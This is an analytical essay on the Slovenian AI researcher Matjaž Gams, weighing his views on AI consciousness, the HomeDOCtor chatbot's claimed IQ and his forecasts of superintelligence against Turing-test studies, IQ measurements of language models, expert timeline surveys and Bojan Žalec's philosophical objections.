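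As a remedy, Bratko wanted a rule requiring a label on every computer-generated text, an idea he credited to Russell. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly adopts this idea. Providers must mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable way, and publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Gams replied that people always try to restrict and criticize new things, whether cars, steam engines or AI. Bratko answered that he wanted only to remove the technology's harmful effects, not to abolish it. Cars are a poor example for Gams's argument, because societies accepted them along with number plates, driving licences and safety rules. Gams did not oppose all such rules, and agreed that people must know where an AI system's data come from.

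Gams reportedly gave an interview to Vida Petrovčič of RTV Slovenija, the national broadcaster, in June 2023, but no transcript has turned up, so this account of his views relies on print and lectures. In October he and Mojca Ciglarič wrote in their foreword to the conference proceedings that programs like ChatGPT had brought significant progress "towards superintelligence, towards singularity, and the flourishing of human civilization". They dismissed the comparison between AI and nuclear war, saying that nobody had offered a reasonably coherent scenario in which, for example, "a 100x smarter GPT could endanger people".

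Four months earlier, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already described several such scenarios, including the deliberate use of AI to make biological weapons and the loss of control over systems that pursue their own goals. These may be unlikely, but the foreword does not discuss them. Gams himself had suggested a possible route in 2021, the spread of a superintelligence through smart devices.

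### Switching off a conscious program

Asked in the Delo interview whether AI would ever have the status of a living being, Bratko said "nonsense, never". Gams agreed that it should not, but said people would have to think about it once AI passed the Turing test. He said nobody may simply "switch off" a dog as they would a car or a program, and asked what should then apply to "a truly conscious and intelligent program".

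AI has since met his condition, at least in short conversations. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of five-minute conversations, compared with 67% for real people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a program and a person at the same time and decided which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

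But passing the test does not show that a program is conscious, as Gams himself concluded in his October 2023 paper. He listed ChatGPT's wide knowledge and ability to adapt to a conversation as arguments in its favour, and its lack of understanding, inconsistent answers and absence of emotion as arguments against. Passing the Turing test is therefore a weak reason to raise the question he had asked in March, because the reason not to switch off a dog, which cannot converse, is that it can feel.

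The paper also examined consciousness more directly, using the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory starts from five properties of experience: it exists for the subject, has a structure of different parts, is specific, forms a unified whole, and has definite limits. Gams found superficial counterparts to the last four in ChatGPT. For example, its network has many parts and combines them into one coherent answer. He thought it probably lacked the first, since it has no feelings or self-awareness, and concluded that it was not conscious. His evidence was his own judgment from decades of work in the field and ChatGPT's answers about itself, which he suspected its makers had largely written by hand. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), he and a co-author, Kramar, found in 2024 that ChatGPT was more advanced than earlier AI in integrating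 information but still fundamentally different from human consciousness.

Tononi's theory would have led more directly to the same verdict. In this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on what the system says or which program it runs. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, concluded that conventional digital computers would experience next to nothing even while simulating an entire human brain. If they are right, a superintelligence running on such hardware would not be conscious either, and switching it off would not raise the problem that Gams saw with the dog.

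## Superintelligence "within a few years": lectures and papers, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 Gams concluded that ChatGPT was not conscious. A year later, in *Intelligent Revolution*, he wrote of "human-like properties such as consciousness" in advanced GPT models. The paper's page headers name the 2023 conference, but it must date from 2024 because it mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May.

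The paper's main argument is that AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace while human society stagnates. As evidence of the advance, Gams lists one milestone a year, from a program that joined the top players of the video game StarCraft II in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He blames the stagnation on "decadent ideologies" and cites two works of political criticism, Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* and Patrick Deneen's *Why Liberalism Failed*, but no measurements. The Slovenian press, including Mladina in July 2026, has contested his views on demography and climate.

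He thinks people can escape the stagnation by merging with their devices. He counts phones, wearable sensors and language models as extensions of the mind, and argues that any measure of human intellect should now include them. By that measure, he writes, the merger is multiplying human intelligence several times over. He illustrates this with a diagram but gives no data. When he presented the same idea in his 2012 lecture, he said that people with computers stay ahead of computers alone only as long as they add something the computers lack. The 2024 paper omits this condition, although it matters more as AI improves, because a person would contribute little to a superintelligence that did everything better by itself.

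### Consciousness in GPT models

Gams cites his study with Kramar from earlier in 2024 for the remark about consciousness, but their findings do not support the claim that consciousness has emerged. They found only that ChatGPT integrates information better than earlier AI, and that it is still fundamentally different from human consciousness. Gams is more careful elsewhere in the later paper, where he writes that the models "mimic" cognitive processes and could help people create artificial consciousness one day. He may have meant only that the models imitate some features of consciousness.

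The main objection is that such imitation is not evidence for or against consciousness. Language models learn from text by conscious people, much of it about their inner lives, so they would sound conscious whether or not they were. An article in Scientific American makes this argument about chatbots.

Some researchers therefore examine how the systems work. RealKM's *Why ChatGPT isn't conscious but future AI systems might be* (2023) describes a list of 14 indicators taken from theories of the brain. According to one of these theories, global workspace theory, consciousness depends on a bottleneck that selects information and makes it available to the whole system. Cho (2025) tried Tononi's theory on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He switched off its attention heads, the parts that relate each word to earlier ones, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.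 Removing a single head had little effect, and Cho concluded that current models integrate a negligible amount of information. But prediction is only a stand-in for integrated information, and Tononi applies his theory to hardware, not programs.

None of this rules out conscious AI in the near future. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

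### The lectures of 2025

In the abstract for *Superintelligence is Coming*, his keynote at the Croatian computing convention MIPRO, Gams wrote that progress in language models suggests superintelligence "could become a reality within a few years". The convention's website dates the abstract 24 May 2025. He gave the same estimate in almost the same words in a talk in Skopje, *Superintelligence is coming - how and when?*. The abstract for that talk is undated, and the file's web address suggests 2020. But the talk is probably from 2025, because Gams describes his medical chatbot HomeDOCtor in the abstract as already running around the clock, and regular use began only about January 2025.

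In both abstracts he names the American futurist Ray Kurzweil as his inspiration. Kurzweil forecast human-like AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. A few years from 2025 fits the 2029 date, but Gams was speaking of superintelligence, which goes well beyond human-like AI. He was more certain that it would come than about when. In their foreword to the *Proceedings of the 28th International Multiconference Information Society* (2025), he and Mojca Ciglarič wrote that superintelligence and singularity "will shape the future of human civilization", without giving a date.

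Gams complained in both talks that society adapts too slowly, and he urged the use of AI in education, public administration and healthcare. In 2024 he had recommended AI courses from elementary school on, and regulation that promotes research without adding bureaucracy. The 2025 conference gave its "Information Lemon", a mock award, to the lack of compulsory computing lessons in Slovenian primary schools. His proposals are reasonable ways to benefit from current AI, but they have little to do with a superintelligence that may be a few years away. A ten-year-old who started an AI course in 2025 might still be at school when superintelligence arrived, and lessons in using AI would not help anyone control it.

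### A virtual doctor with an IQ of 150

His main example of successful adaptation was HomeDOCtor, which he introduced at MIPRO as a virtual doctor "with an estimated IQ of 150". Researchers in his group built it with medical students and doctors. It advises people with mild or moderate complaints and tells them whether to see a doctor. This is useful in Slovenia, where 140,000 people have no personal physician, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *HomeDOCtor* page. The program looks up passages in a collection of medical guidelines and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

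Gams did not explain the figure in either abstract, and no IQ test of HomeDOCtor has turned up. In *Evaluating a Nationally Localized AI Chatbot for Personalized Primary Care Guidance*, Gams, Horvat and colleagues (2025) tested HomeDOCtor on 100 short patient descriptions and 150 internal medicine exam questions. Medical guidelines would hardly help a program solve IQ puzzles, so the IQ probably belongs to one of the general language models that users can choose in HomeDOCtor, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

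The closest thing to a source is a paper from that October. Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, took scores from TrackingAI, a website that gives IQ-style tests to language models. One test is a public quiz from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, and the other is a private set of questions. The researchers placed the results on the usual human scale:

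IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Here z is the distance from the human average in standard deviations. An IQ of 150 means z = 3.33, and about one person in 2,300 scores higher.

| | Best models, May 2024 | Best models, September 2025 | Straight-line projection for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Mensa quiz | about 80 | about 140 | 170 |
| Private test | about 70 | about 125 | 145 |

Even the later scores are below the 150 Gams had quoted in May. The gap between the two tests is also large, since about one person in 260 scores above 140 and one in 21 scores above 125. Jaš and Gams suspect that some models' training data included the Mensa questions, and they consider the private test more robust.

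An IQ score is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others, and on much else. This need not be true of programs. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above 100 on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Today's language models are far more versatile, and their scores on different tests rise together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac ask whether this reflects general intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have learned. Jaš and Gams themselves warn that talk of AI surpassing human IQ "might be misleading". The projected 170 is especially doubtful as a measurement, since only about one person in 650,000 would exceed it and no test-maker has enough such people to calibrate the scale.

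The scores show rapid progress on abstract puzzles but are weak evidence of medical safety. In another paper in the same proceedings, Horvat, Roštan, Jaš and Gams advise clinics to prefer systems that defer to a human expert when needed, and not to infer safety from general reasoning tests alone. HomeDOCtor's website warns users that the system has limited accuracy and cannot replace a doctor.

### Multiple knowledge and the path to superintelligence

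In an online seminar at the University of Ljubljana on 2 April 2025, titled *Superintelligence and Human Civilization*, Gams connected superintelligence with his old theory, the principle of multiple knowledge. He described a path from large language models to AGI and then to superintelligence, and called the principle "central" to that path. In this version of the principle, intelligence emerges when diverse computational processes interact, and exceeds what any single model can do. Gams does not explain in the abstract how more interaction would lead from one stage to the next.

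He also announced that he would use Chomsky's hierarchy to explore the limits of AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into four classes by the kind of machine needed to recognize them, from simple devices with a fixed number of states up to Turing machines. The hierarchy shows which problems each type of machine can solve in principle. It doesn't measure how intelligent a program is, and it cannot distinguish one program from several, because a single Turing machine can simulate any number of others.

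Whether a language model already counts as multiple depends on how one counts. On a generous count, a large network consists of many interacting processes, because it contains thousands of attention heads that work in parallel in each layer and pass their combined results to the next. But the same is true of GPT-2, which nobody considers an AGI, and even the small neural networks that Gams dismissed in 1993 as little more than numeric filters had many interacting units. On a strict count, a network is one model because a single training process shapes all of it. Language models would then be a counterexample to his general rule that single models do worse, since one network now outperforms older combinations of specialized programs at many tasks. In 2025, Gams, Jamšek and colleagues took a middle position, that the models' way of computing is not yet multiple enough, but they did not say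 how much would be enough.

Teams of AI agents fit the principle better. Each agent is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, and in a team the agents divide the work, exchange messages and check one another's results. This is close to the expert groups Gams started from in 1991 and the interaction he emphasized ten years later. Some people who work with large-scale computing expect superintelligence to take a similar form. Lockwood, a computing researcher, writes in his notes on the subject that it will be "a reasoning model or a collection of interconnected models", though the first of these options is a single model rather than a team.

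Team members that are all copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little, as with the voting programs that share their errors. A fair test of the principle would compare a team with a single agent that uses the same total computing power, so that the team could not win just by computing more. A win by the team could support the general thesis about performance, but it would not be enough to establish the strong thesis that intelligence is impossible without multiplicity.

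The principle does not predict a date, because it contains no growth rate and no number of processes at which AGI or superintelligence begins. Since 1995 Gams has also held that multiplicity is necessary but not sufficient. In 2001 he used the principle to explain why computers were not intelligent, and in 2025 to explain how they would become superintelligent. Both explanations can be true if the multiplicity of programs increased in between, but he has not measured whether it did. His "few years" must come from the two grounds he gives in the other lectures, the recent pace of progress and Kurzweil.

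### An oath for researchers

Gams also announced an oath of researchers for the April seminar, listing it alongside human longevity with the aim of "ensuring AI benefits humanity". On his web page, he introduces the oath by asking what science is in a time of fake news, and says scientists must fight for science and prevent its "faking and distortion".

This could help against the real danger that researchers or companies misreport what their systems do. It is a weak safeguard against superintelligence, because honest scientists can still build a system they fail to control, and those most willing to take risks are the least likely to swear an oath or keep it. Licensing bodies back doctors' oaths and can stop a doctor from practising, but AI researchers need no licence. Gams's campaign to ban autonomous weapons was more demanding, because a treaty would bind governments.

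### How his timing compares

Some heads of AI companies were at least as optimistic as Gams in 2025. Lockwood quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted that January that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a more limited forecast on 25 November 2026. He put the chance of "minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

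Outside the companies, expectations were much more cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction.

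These forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest, because the milestones differ. Legg's system would only have to match ordinary people, whereas the panel's would have to beat very good professionals at everything from law to teaching, so a single occupation that was hard to automate could delay it for years. Superintelligence is harder than Legg's milestone, and in most fields harder than the panel's, because it must exceed people by a wide margin. Gams's timing is therefore right only if AGI comes soon and superintelligence follows soon after. The usual argument for such a short gap is that AI would take over AI research and speed it up. Gams does not make that argument in his abstracts, although in 2012 he expected truly intelligent computers to accelerate their own development.

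No 2026 statement by Gams on superintelligence has turned up, so it is unclear whether he has changed his estimate. It is too early to call the estimate wrong, a year and a half after the MIPRO keynote.

### Žalec's case against superintelligence

The most detailed opposing argument from Slovenia appeared before the lectures and does not mention Gams. In *Človeški podobna umetna inteligenca in superinteligenca* (2024), Bojan Žalec, a philosopher at the University of Ljubljana's Faculty of Theology, argues that neither human-like AI nor superintelligence is likely. He accepts that deep-learning systems are intelligent in the minimal sense of solving problems independently, but denies that this leads to intelligence like ours.

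Žalec's argument against human-like AI follows Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. On this view, a learning system succeeds because its designers fit it to one kind of task, so successful systems are narrow. A network trained to recognize faces, for example, does not learn to calculate taxes. People also choose their own problems, which takes intuition, and nobody knows how to program that. They also reason by abduction, inferring a likely explanation from what they observe, while machine learning only generalizes from past cases. Žalec illustrates the danger of such generalizing with a turkey that is fed at nine every morning and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer cuts its throat on Christmas Eve.

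Gams has a good reply to the objection that AI is narrow. A single language model can now write programs, translate, solve olympiad problems and answer questions about both faces and taxes. Even if each component were narrow, the principle of multiple knowledge would let many of them form a general system. The points about intuition and abduction are harder to settle because, much as with Bratko's doubts about meaning, nobody can state exactly what the ability consists of, so nobody can show that a machine lacks it when its answers are good. A system could also be far better than people at solving problems while people still choose which problems to solve.

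Žalec relies on a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet to argue against superintelligence. Chollet argued that no intelligence is general, because each is adapted to a way of life, and that what people achieve depends on their circumstances. Most people with a very high IQ do nothing remarkable, which is another reason not to read much into HomeDOCtor's 150. Chollet also argued that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools and civilization. Gams started from almost the same premise in 2024, when he described people merging with their devices, but drew the opposite conclusion. Chollet thought a clever machine would still be only one part of a slowly developing civilization. He observed that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate despite ever more researchers and better tools, because the remaining problems get harder, and he expected intelligence to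 grow linearly too.

Measurements of AI since then support part of this. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of ability. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Jaš and Gams also fitted straight lines to their IQ scores. Whether growth looks straight or curved depends partly on how the scale is built, but neither measure shows an explosion. Žalec's conclusion still does not follow, because steady growth that continues for long enough will pass any fixed level, including the human one.

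Žalec also argues that human intelligence has long existed without turning into superintelligence, so there is little reason to expect it of human-like AI. Like the turkey's reasoning, this assumes that the future will resemble the past. It also ignores that engineers, and increasingly AI systems, can copy and rewrite software, while people cannot do either with their brains.

Žalec's objection to the forecasts is harder for Gams to answer. He complains that believers in superintelligence can never be wrong, because they can always postpone a missed date by a few decades. Gams wrote that superintelligence "could" come "within a few years", and this wording sets no date after which its absence would count against him.
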